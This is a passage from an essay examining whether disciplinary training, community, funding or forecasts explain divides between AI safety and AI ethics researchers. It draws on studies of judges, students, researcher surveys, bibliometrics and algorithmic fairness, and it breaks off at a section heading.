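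Ash and colleagues measure economics language by how close the words in a judge's opinions are to terms such as "externalities", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". These estimates come from their October 2024 manuscript, which has the same main findings as the published abstract. The standard error indicates how uncertain each estimate is, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

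| Outcome | Change after the course | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language, within six years | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.13 |
| Economics language, all years | +0.03 standard deviations | 0.10 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies, within six years | +16 percentage points | 7 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies, all years | +17 percentage points | 5 |
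| Prison sentence given, all crimes | +6 percentage points | 3 |
| Prison sentence given, non-drug crimes | +8 percentage points | 3 |

Judges who attended the course before 1987, when law and economics was still fairly new, increased their use of economics language the most. The difference in language disappeared in the long run, possibly because judges who had not yet attended picked up the same vocabulary. The effect on votes against agencies did not fade, so a reader who looked only for economic terms in later opinions might miss any continuing influence on decisions.

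The result on language is the easiest to believe, at least for the short run, because judges' writing shows no sign of changing before they attended. The effect is not statistically significant when Ash and colleagues add judges who never attended, but they consider those judges a poor comparison group because their use of economic ideas was already rising faster.

The estimate for agencies is less certain. In most versions of the analysis, judges had already begun to turn against the agencies in the three years before the course, so changing views may have led them to apply. In several versions that earlier shift disappears and the effect of the course remains, but Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out the other explanation. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are roughly compatible with an effect of anywhere from 3 to 29 percentage points within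 six years.

In a 1993 case, the Environmental Protection Agency wanted local companies to pay for a new water supply after the groundwater was polluted. Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected the agency's decision and criticised its "unrestrained spending discretion". He saw the problem as an agency without limits on its spending, while another judge might have started with the companies and the water. One opinion can't show that the course caused this, but it illustrates what a change of framing could look like in a ruling.

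The sentencing result is odder, because the course hardly dealt with crime. The economic theory of deterrence may have carried over. If a crime brings in $1,000 and the courts punish one offender in ten, a penalty has to cost the offender more than $10,000 to make the crime a bad bet on average:

0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000

A judge who learned to think like this has a reason to sentence severely when few offenders get caught. But economists also count the burden prison places on taxpayers, families and the economy, so the same training could have made judges more lenient. Ash and colleagues did not predict whether it would make judges harsher or more lenient. They suggest that the effect was weaker for drug crimes because lecturers such as Friedman wanted to legalise drugs. This is plausible, but their separate estimates for drug and non-drug crimes are too uncertain to show that the effects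 differ.

Ash and colleagues calculate that the course persuaded about 9 percent of the judges who were open to persuasion to vote conservatively in economic cases, similar to estimates of how Fox News affected Republican voting. But this figure is uncertain because it rests on an effect of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 7, so the true effect could be zero. An earlier working-paper version also included more lenient antitrust rulings among its main findings. The published abstract leaves them out, and the evidence for them is weak, with only about 100 cases in the main short-run sample.

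Even if the course changed the judges, it is hard to say which part was responsible. Manne invited liberal as well as conservative economists, but one regular lecturer said Manne kept the liberals to harmless topics. The organisers also sent judges reading material afterwards and invited them to more events. Republican appointees who attended became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. The course may therefore have worked partly as political persuasion and partly through the people the judges met.

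But each judge is compared with the same judge earlier, so party loyalty alone does not explain the results. Robert Carter, a former civil rights lawyer who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists at the course held "Neanderthal views" on race and social policy. He still said the course had taught him that "social good comes at a price". Someone can adopt a discipline's way of posing a question while disliking the politics of the people who teach it.

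The evidence on judges only partly supports the claim about engineers. The judges were experienced lawyers, and a few weeks of economics seems to have changed some of their decisions, so a degree of several years could plausibly do more. But if a short course can override a legal education so quickly, a degree may not have a lasting effect on how anyone frames problems, and what an engineer read or heard at work last year may matter as much.

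### Do economics and law students arrive different?

Students are easier to study than judges, and researchers have paid particular attention to economics students because of their reputation for selfishness. Ariel Rubinstein (2006), an economist who criticizes how his subject is taught, asked Israeli students to advise a company with 196 workers. Keeping all of them would bring a small profit, but the company would earn the most by keeping 100 and dismissing 96. Almost half of the economics students chose to keep exactly 100, compared with about a quarter of the law students and even fewer of the mathematics and philosophy students.

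Most of these students saw a table of profits. Rubinstein gave others a formula, in which x is the number of workers who keep their jobs and profit is in millions:

profit = 2√x − 0.1x − 8

A student who has taken calculus sets the slope to zero and gets 1/√x = 0.1, so x = 100. A large majority of the students given the formula chose 100, including students outside economics. When shown the table, the mathematicians had been among the least willing to dismiss so many workers, so their training had not made them indifferent to jobs. The formula turned the dilemma into a familiar exercise with one correct answer. In the same way, an engineer may treat the benefits agency as an optimisation problem when given a data set and a score, but see a dispute about power when given a claimant's complaint.

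Rubinstein's comparison between subjects cannot show whether economics courses made students keener on profit. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier investigated the effect of studying economics at the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to give money to two social funds. In a 2003 article they concluded that studying economics did not make students less generous, and that the difference between economics students and others was a selection effect. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) looked at donations at the University of Washington. They found that selection explained why economics majors gave less, but that students of other subjects became less generous after taking an economics course. Perhaps people who choose economics already think the way an introductory course teaches, so the course changes them less than it changes other students. If the same is true of engineering,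 a technical course might have its largest effects on lawyers and sociologists.

The closest thing to a randomized experiment comes from Yale Law School, which assigns students to their first-term teachers more or less at random. Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits (2009) asked students there to divide money between themselves and another person, and varied the cost of giving. When each dollar given up is worth two to the other person, a student who cares mainly about efficiency will give up more because the total grows, while one who cares mainly about equality can give up less because each dollar goes further. Students whose teachers had a background in economics were more selfish and more concerned with efficiency than those whose teachers came from the humanities. Selection is unlikely to explain the difference, since the students did not choose their teachers.

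In a later comparison, published in *Science* in 2015, Fisman, Pamela Jakiela and the same two colleagues found that about four-fifths of Yale law students favoured efficiency over equality, compared with about half of a national sample of Americans. Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the students by more than ten to one, so supporting the party that talks more about inequality evidently doesn't stop people from choosing efficiency when they divide money. The gap may have existed before the students began law school, since Yale admits very unusual people, but it is one more reason not to expect a legal education to produce the power framing.

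Teaching does not always have this effect. Daniele Girardi, Samuel Bowles and their colleagues followed students through four intermediate microeconomics courses with different content and found no discernible effect on their selfishness and little effect on their policy opinions. Brief lessons can also have opposite political effects. Ash and colleagues cite one experiment in which a short economics lesson changed how people behaved in games where players contribute to a common fund, and another in which a short video about the trade-off between redistribution and efficiency increased support for progressive taxes. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that economics teaching has a single effect. What the teacher chooses to emphasise probably matters, as it seems to have done at Manne's institute.

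Michael Mumford and his colleagues (2010) compared fields more directly. They gave 258 doctoral students in the health, biological and social sciences problems relevant to their fields, and scored how well they defined the problem, combined concepts and generated ideas. Students in different fields did well at different skills, but more experienced students did not score differently from less experienced ones. If doctoral training created these differences, scores would probably change with experience. The students may have already differed when they chose their fields, or they may have learned their habits as undergraduates. The scores also measured skill, and a student can define a problem skilfully under either framing.

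### What the evidence can show about engineers and AI

None of these researchers compared engineers with lawyers on a question about who should control a technology. The surveys of AI researchers cover the right people and subject, but they have no comparison group like Manne's waiting list. The experiments are therefore useful mainly for showing which explanations are realistic.

| Study | What it can show | What it cannot show about engineers and AI |
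|---|---|---|
| **Voss and colleagues** | Political scientists approach a political problem differently from chemists, even outside their own region. | Whether engineers who know a lot about institutions would still prefer technical causes. |
| **Dearborn and Simon; Walsh; Beyer and colleagues** | Experience can narrow what people notice, but so can asking for only one problem. | Whether an engineering degree has the same effect as a job in a department. |
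| **Ash and colleagues** | A short course can probably change the decisions of experienced professionals. | Whether technical training pushes people towards the design framing, or how long it would last. |
| **Rubinstein** | Economics students make different choices, and a formula encourages people to optimise. | Whether engineers' choices come from their courses or from who they were before. |
| **Frey and Meier; Bauman and Rose** | Much of the gap between economics students and others exists before they study it. | How far alignment researchers already differed when they chose computer science. |
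| **Fisman and colleagues (2009)** | Teachers can influence what students value, even within one law school. | Whom those students would blame if people lost influence to AI. |
| **Mumford and colleagues** | Doctoral students in different fields have different strengths in solving problems. | When such differences begin, or whether engineers and lawyers differ in the same way. |

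## Is discipline what divides AI researchers?

AI researchers fall into groups that seldom work together or discuss each other's ideas, but it is less clear that their disciplines are the reason. The studies that measure this divide sort people by what they work on now, where they publish or which words appear in their papers, not by the subject of their degree. These studies are still more direct evidence than experiments on judges or sales executives, because they concern AI researchers.

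### A survey of 93 researchers

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers who work on AI safety or ethics, and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mainly from attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two fields together. As their primary research area, 32 participants chose technical work (including alignment), 26 chose sociotechnical work (including psychology, STS and other social science), 25 chose governance (policy, law and economics), and 10 chose normative questions in philosophy and ethics.

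Bo and colleagues wanted to know why research on AI's harms so rarely studies people. Participants read about four risks and rated, on a five-point scale, how useful various methods would be for dealing with each. Some were human methods, which collect data from people, such as testing whether a new feature helps a judge who uses AI make fairer decisions. Others were non-human, such as running the AI on a set of test questions about social bias.

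The researchers then used a mixed-effects model, which allows for the fact that some people give higher ratings than others whatever the question. In simplified form, it estimates how much more useful a participant finds human methods:

human rating − non-human rating = 0.74 − 0.38 (low risk) − 0.33 (future risk) − 0.32 (technical researcher) − 0.24 (governance researcher)

The 0.74 is the estimate for a sociotechnical researcher who is considering a serious risk that already exists. Each of the other numbers applies only if the description in brackets fits. Adding them up gives these estimates for the four scenarios:

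| Scenario | Sociotechnical | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI tools spread biased decisions** (high risk, current) | +0.74 | +0.50 | +0.42 |
| **Misaligned AI causes human extinction** (high risk, future) | +0.41 | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| **Programmers lose their skills** (low risk, current) | +0.36 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| **Smaller languages disappear** (low risk, future) | +0.03 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

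Technical researchers favoured human methods less than sociotechnical researchers did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). But it is fairly small, at a third of a point, which is about as much as everyone's preference shifted when the risk lay in the future. In three of the four scenarios, the model still predicts that technical researchers rate human methods slightly higher than the alternatives.

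The governance researchers do not fit any theory that sets engineers against lawyers and social scientists. Their estimate is closer to the technical researchers' than to the sociotechnical researchers', although it does not differ significantly from either. They also did human research about as often as the technical researchers. Both groups reported about twice as much trouble as the sociotechnical researchers from not knowing how to carry out such studies. People may value methods they know how to use, as the law of the instrument predicts, and lawyers may know as little as engineers about running experiments on people.

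Technical researchers also collaborated across research areas significantly less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. But the areas overlap, since 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one.

Bo and colleagues found no significant difference in how serious the groups considered the risks, although governance researchers thought the risks were more likely to have appeared already. This counts against the idea that technical researchers undervalued human methods because they cared less about harm to people, since they should then have rated biased decisions and lost skills as less serious than other participants did. The survey therefore suggests that the groups differ more in their methods than in their concern about the risks. Several interviewees agreed, and one philosopher or ethicist said of the two fields that "the methods are different, but the mental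 structure is the same".

That agreement may partly reflect who took part. People who attend a conference on both safety and ethics probably have more in common than people who avoid it. Also, with only 93 participants, a moderate difference could go unnoticed.

The survey also provides little evidence about the design and power framings, because it did not require participants to name a cause or a culprit. Its extinction scenario gave them the design framing's explanation, that AI might develop goals misaligned with human values. The methods offered for this scenario were interpretability research, expert testing, automated tests and interviews with teams that had deployed powerful systems, and participants who thought the real problem was who owned the AI had no way to say so.

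The interviews are more useful for understanding why people work as they do. One sociotechnical student described an adviser who mainly wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that seemed important while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. A technical researcher gave up a roughly $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. The student and the technical researcher both wanted to study the human questions, so the obstacle can't have been a blind spot left by their training. Knorr Cetina's theory, which emphasises equipment and colleagues, fits their accounts better.

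### Who writes with whom

Bibliometric studies, which analyse publications statistically, cover many more researchers but provide much less information about each one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller searched for 114 terms associated with AI safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 associated with AI ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

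Each remaining paper received a score:

safety score = safety terms found ÷ (safety terms found + ethics terms found)

A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. Roytburg and Miller classified papers that scored 1 as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They found 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers, but only 609 mixed ones, or 9.5 percent of the total. They scored authors the same way, by combining the scores of their papers.

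Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. This figure is the best support for the idea of a deep divide, but it is hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, yet 51 percent of authors in this network had a mixed record. Many researchers evidently write about both subjects, even if they seldom do so in the same paper.

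Roytburg and Miller also report that the links between the two fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most of that concentration therefore arises because a few people write with a great many others, and it would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

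The distances between authors are better evidence of separation. Chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. But chains of this length connect only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, so it is difficult to think of them as a close-knit camp.

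### Who discusses whose ideas

Researchers can read and answer each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined this in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* by looking at how AI ethics and AI safety researchers treat each other's ideas in their papers. Their collection of 3,555 papers is roughly half ethics and half safety. The ethics half includes every paper since 2018 from the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection of safety papers.

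A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. One measured engagement, meaning how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. The other measured integration, meaning how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high produces four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disengagement** | Low | Low | Keeps to its own field's questions | 3,373 |
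| **Compartmentalised coexistence** | Low | High | Includes both sets of concerns but avoids the disagreements between them | 72 |
| **Critical bridging** | High | High | Examines the disagreements and looks for shared problems | 59 |
| **Radical confrontation** | High | Low | Tries to discredit the other field's approach | 32 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4 percent of the total, excluding 19 papers whose full text was unavailable. The scores cannot show whether this disengagement is a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it. A paper on making an image classifier resistant to noise counts as disengaged, although its authors may have had no reason to bring up ethics. So does a paper that cites the other field without discussing it. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40 percent of the safety papers mention the other field at least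 once. Without a similar count for two other neighbouring fields, nobody can tell whether 95.4 percent is unusually high or normal for specialised fields.

The classification also involves a good deal of judgement. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the language model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where those reasons convinced them, so the later figures are not an independent check.

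Papers in either field rarely confront the other openly, though ethics papers do so more than four times as often as safety papers (1.48 percent against 0.34 percent). Some argue that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack. The two fields meet most often over value alignment. Bridging papers discuss whose values a system should learn and use safety methods to teach them, while confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. This is close to Kasy's question about who chooses the objective, so the disagreement between the design and power framings does appear in a small share of this literature.

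### Why safety and ethics are a rough proxy

Neither study was designed to compare engineers with social scientists, and their categories match that distinction badly. Roytburg and Miller's collection contained 2,959 pure ethics papers, but only 1,349 papers of any kind came from AIES and FAccT. At least 1,610 of the pure ethics papers, more than half, must therefore have come from conferences on machine learning, language processing or computer security, where most authors are computer scientists. So much of the divide that Roytburg and Miller measured seems to be between people with similar degrees, which a difference in training cannot easily explain.

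The categories are not much better at separating the design framing from the power framing. The ethics terms include "power asymmetry" and "labor rights", but also "debiasing" and "fairness metrics". A computer scientist who adjusts a hiring program until it treats men and women alike is correcting a specification, but would still count as an ethics researcher. The safety terms include "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom", which describe competition among companies and governments. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, although researchers often use the two words to mean much the same thing.

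Whether a paper belongs to safety or ethics is still somewhat related to its framing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only ethics papers were concerned with injustice and with people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, and that labour conditions featured much more in ethics papers than in safety papers. Someone who reads mostly ethics papers will therefore see the power framing more often. But counting safety and ethics papers doesn't measure how common each framing is.

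The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics also depends on who defines the fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it appealing but in tension with how people in the field talk. Under that definition, most AI ethics would be part of AI safety, and the studies would have measured a division within one field. Gradual disempowerment is hard to assign to either field for the same reason. The idea comes from alignment researchers and concerns an existential catastrophe, but Bo and colleagues list it alongside emotional dependence on chatbots as a harm that people experience when they interact with AI.

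### A community with its own institutions

The places where researchers pick up their ideas might explain the divide if their degrees don't. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Shazeda Ahmed's own doctorate is from Berkeley's School of Information.

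The values come largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and from longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Ahmed and colleagues look at four activities through which the community keeps itself going:

- **Forums and career advice.** Newcomers meet the ideas online or in student groups, and advisers steer them towards jobs where they can act on them.
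- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, which affects what seems urgent.
- **Research papers.** Members turn these concerns into technical problems that others can work on, and often share the results on the same forums.
- **Prize competitions.** Funders pay for answers to questions they consider important, which also attracts new people.

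Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student in the United States who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a reading group, finds the community's forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety research in the evenings. The student learns the skills to work on AI from the degree but picks up the problem to work on from the community. A law student who joined the same reading group might well take up the same problem.

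The prizes show how hard it can be to tell a closed community from an open one. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates about advanced AI. The fund was willing to reward disagreement, but it also chose the question, which directed effort towards predicting AI and away from, say, the ownership of AI companies. The community continued after FTX went bankrupt that November.

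Ahmed has since become more critical. According to the summary of the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she now describes a community that sustains itself by reproducing a sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American fears of China.

### What AI safety researchers can reply

A belief spread by a community can still be true. Doctors also share schools, journals and employers, and few people doubt that germs cause disease for that reason. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics and other parallel communities largely out of their study, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than its critics are. AI ethics has its own conferences, terms and heroes, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that researchers have hardly studied it in this way.

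AI safety researchers can also say that they built their own institutions because universities would not accept them. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, as overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to chatbots. The forums are odd in some ways, but they offer quick and detailed criticism.

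These reasons justify publishing outside journals, but they do less to justify talking mostly to friends. Krueger reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave him three explanations for avoiding the usual venues: they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, they were too busy, and they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

A more interesting defence is that the subject requires different methods. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that ordinary AI research tries to show that a system can do something, while alignment research has to show that it will not do something, even when someone provokes it. An average score is of little use for this, because a system that behaves well in 99.9 percent of tests may be excellent by normal standards, but a safety researcher needs to know about the other 0.1 percent.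 If Navaie is right, technical researchers' preference for automated tests may come partly from the problem rather than their education, since they can run millions of such tests, while a study with 200 people would probably miss a rare failure.

If Navaie is right, the field also needs much stricter checking than it now has. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external testing of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. The sample is very small, and Navaie classified the papers alone, but a field that has to prove the absence of danger has particular reason to have outsiders check its work. Transformer mentions researchers who compare studies of scheming AI with ape-language research fifty years ago, when small groups of enthusiasts read too much into what their animals did.

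### Communities, funders and employers

The simplest alternative to the training explanation is that people pick up a framing from whoever recruited them. Transformer reports that many prominent alignment researchers joined the field because of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction. Later recruits often come through programmes such as MATS, which pairs beginners with mentors. Applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years. People in the field also hire their friends, partly because vetting strangers takes time.

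If recruitment matters most, a lawyer and an engineer who entered the field through the same forum should describe disempowerment in similar terms. Two engineers should differ if one entered through a safety forum and the other through an AI ethics conference. If degrees matter most, engineers should agree with each other however they entered the field. The large number of ethics papers at computer science conferences supports the recruitment explanation, but only indirectly, because nobody has asked the papers' authors how they entered the field.

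It may also be wrong to treat recruitment and training as competing explanations. MATS is itself a form of training, and if a few weeks of economics could change how experienced judges decided cases, a short alignment programme could change a graduate's idea of what the problem is. The framing would then come from training in alignment rather than from an engineering degree.

Funding can shape research without changing anyone's beliefs. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with strong ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this. Because a few donors support so many of the field's organisations and training programmes, their view of which problems matter is likely to influence what others choose to study.

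Employers can influence research more directly, by controlling what gets published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most of the feedback from outside the research team was about appearances. Researchers learned to avoid projects they might not be able to publish. A company that works this way could keep questions about ownership and control out of its published research even if the people it hired were well aware of them.

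Job changes can test whether funding or training shapes how researchers frame disempowerment. If funding does, an engineer who leaves an AI company for a university should start to write more about corporate power without any new education, and what company employees publish should differ from what they say in private. If training does, the framing should stay the same after the move, and should be the same in public and in private. But people may leave a company because they have already changed their minds, so their views before the move matter too.

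### Expectations about AI and political values

People who disagree about how capable AI will become have reason to frame disempowerment differently, whatever they studied. Someone who expects machines to outperform every human expert within a few years will probably doubt that shareholders can keep control of them, and will worry about the machines' goals. Someone who thinks AI will remain an unreliable product will see the companies selling it as the only actors powerful enough to blame. The ethics papers that accuse safety researchers of assuming too much about AI's abilities dispute the researchers' forecast at least as much as their framing.

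Expectations about when AGI will arrive could also explain some working habits. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might think there is no time to write papers. Such a person would also have little use for a study that follows workers for five years.

If forecasts explain the framing, people who change their forecast should also change their framing. A sociologist who came to expect much more powerful AI should start to worry about its objectives, and an engineer who stopped expecting rapid progress should become more interested in AI companies. If training explained the framing, we would expect no such shift, since their degrees would be the same. Bo and colleagues can't settle this, because they asked participants whether risks had already appeared, not how capable they expected AI to become.

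Political values might matter most for blame, where the professions' published work differs most. If politics is the cause, that difference should shrink when researchers compare people with similar political views, though some of it should remain if training has an effect of its own. There is almost no evidence either way. Bo and colleagues did not collect detailed information about participants' politics, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left political values and funding out of their analysis but acknowledged that both may contribute to the divide.

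A questionnaire about left and right would probably miss some relevant values, such as longtermism. Longtermism gives people a reason to put extinction ahead of present injustice, and longtermists can disagree about taxes or trade unions. But an AI company that caused extinction would still be responsible for it, so longtermism may explain which risks people study better than whom they hold responsible.

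### Competition between professions

The sociologist Andrew Abbott offers a different explanation in *The System of Professions* (1988). He argues that professions compete for control over kinds of work, which he calls jurisdiction. A profession wins jurisdiction partly by persuading others that a problem is of the sort its members know how to diagnose and treat. One of his main cases is the unhappiness of ordinary Americans, which clergy had long handled through pastoral care. In the early twentieth century, psychiatrists redefined much of it as a psychiatric problem.

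AI disempowerment is a new problem, and no discipline has clear responsibility for it. Governments will need alignment researchers to inspect AI systems and set standards for them if the problem is a technical fault, but lawyers and economists if it is a matter of ownership and rights. Each group gains from its own description of the problem, although its members may fully believe it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh notice something similar in arguments over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, where the answer can affect which work gets funding and influences policy.

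In Abbott's theory, training is part of the explanation, because a profession's specialised knowledge makes its claim believable. But the theory also predicts that the framing will vary with the audience and the stakes. An engineer might insist to a legislature deciding whom to put in charge of a new agency that alignment is a technical problem, but talk freely about corporate greed over dinner. If training alone determined the framing, the engineer would give much the same account in both places.

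The theory does not easily explain why Kulveit and his colleagues asked other disciplines for help, since a profession defending its territory would be unlikely to begin by inviting its rivals in. But it might try to keep the right to define the problem while others did some of the work. Extending the word "alignment" to markets and governments could have that effect, even if nobody intended it.

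## What does the design framing miss?

An engineer who blames disempowerment on a badly specified objective may be right about the objective, but the design framing tends to take for granted the people who wrote the specification, paid for it and can rewrite it. It leaves open whose wants the objective encodes, who can change it after deployment, why anyone would adopt a safer design if that means losing money or control, who would enforce it, and what happens to influence that nobody can measure. Many alignment researchers know this, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that aligning individual systems is not enough.

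Computer scientists have already had a similar argument about fairness. Over roughly the past decade, many have tried to stop decision-making software from treating people unequally by race or sex. They usually defined fairness as a mathematical property and adjusted the software until it had that property. Enough of this work has now been done to judge the results.

### Five traps in making software fair

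In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) blame the field's difficulties on abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Computer science students typically learn about it on their first day. The group, which includes computer scientists, a lawyer and a sociologist, describes five traps that this habit creates for people who want fair software.

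In the framing trap, designers leave out part of the system that determines whether the result is fair. American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. Suppose the software rates 30 percent of black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants as high risk, and a judge jails all the high-risk black defendants but only half of the high-risk white ones. The judge has jailed 30 percent of black defendants and 15 percent of white defendants, even though the software treated the groups equally. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites a real case from Kentucky, where risk scores helped white defendants more than black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities.

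*Science and Technology Studies*, a chapter of online teaching material on machine learning, warns that fair parts can also add up to an unfair whole. Two hiring programs might each pass half of the men and half of the women when tested separately. If both pass the same women but choose men independently of each other, half of the women but only a quarter of the men will get through both.

Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a solution where it doesn't fit. Selbst and colleagues take an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed partly because the engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or how people would pay for electricity.

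In the formalism trap, designers treat a formula as the whole meaning of a contested idea. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica showed that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups. Invented numbers show how both can be right:

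| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 100 | 100 |
| **People who reoffend** | 50 | 20 |
| **People the software flags** | 50 | 20 |
| **Flagged people who reoffend** | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| **Non-reoffenders whom it flags** | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. We can't determine mathematically which of these facts matters more. Selbst and colleagues add that fairness in law often depends on reasons as well as results. For example, an employer may be legally free to dismiss someone, but not because of race.

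Designers fall into the ripple effect trap when they ignore how a new technology changes the people around it. When two otherwise identical hospitals acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who could operate them and interpret the results.

The last is the solutionism trap, in which designers never consider that the best answer may involve no technology. Selbst and colleagues connect it to the law of the instrument, the tendency to rely too much on a familiar tool. They suggest that failing to appear in court may be a sign of poverty. If so, giving defendants bus tickets might help more than predicting more accurately who will miss court.

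Selbst and colleagues partly blame training. They describe the urge to write portable code as "ingrained strongly in almost anyone trained as a computer scientist or engineer", although they did not test this. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness, agrees that engineers liked the subject because it gave them clean technical problems. But he thinks it also appealed to lawyers, because it raised new puzzles under anti-discrimination law. The narrow framing was therefore a mistake that lawyers shared with engineers, since it gave both professions problems that suited their tools.

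### Whose wants does the objective encode?

An objective has to rank outcomes, so it has to weigh some people's wants against others'. A fairness test can hide this step. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, published in its final form in 2021, show how with a simple model of an employer:

profit = average of W × (M − c)

W is 1 if the employer hires an applicant and 0 if not, M is the applicant's "merit" (whatever the employer values), and c is the cost of hiring. Predictive parity, a common definition of fairness, requires the people hired from each group to have the same average merit.

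Suppose M can be only 1 or 0, c lies between them, and the employer predicts M perfectly. The most profitable policy is to hire everyone whose M is 1 and nobody else. The average merit of the people hired is then 1 in every group, so the policy is fair by definition. It would still count as fair if the employer hired 60 percent of one group and 10 percent of another because the second group had gone to worse schools. Even Kasy's employer who screens out likely union members would count as fair, since merit is whatever the employer values.

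Kasy and his co-author Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist, propose asking how the software affects inequality across the whole population, and who picks its objective. To study power, they work backwards from decisions to the weights on each person's wellbeing that would justify them. Suppose a program gives a payment to Ben, who gains one unit of wellbeing, instead of Ann, who would have gained three. That makes sense only if Ben's wellbeing counts at least three times as much as Ann's. The method is good at exposing favouritism, but the weights show whose interests a decision serves, which is not quite the same as who has power, since a kind dictator could give the poor's wellbeing a lot of weight without giving them any say in decisions.

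A designer can reply that every set of rules favours somebody, and that software at least forces people to write their priorities down. Narayanan accepts that conventional bureaucracies rarely make their values explicit. But he also draws on a 1959 paper in which the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials often discover what they value only by choosing between particular policies. If Lindblom is right, an agency that has to state its objective in advance may leave the choice to whoever is most persistent, or to the programmers. Narayanan thinks something similar has happened with donated organs, where allocation software has put measurable benefits ahead of other moral considerations with little public debate.

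The reply would be stronger if the public had a good way to choose. In 2023, OpenAI argued that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

### Who can change it after deployment?

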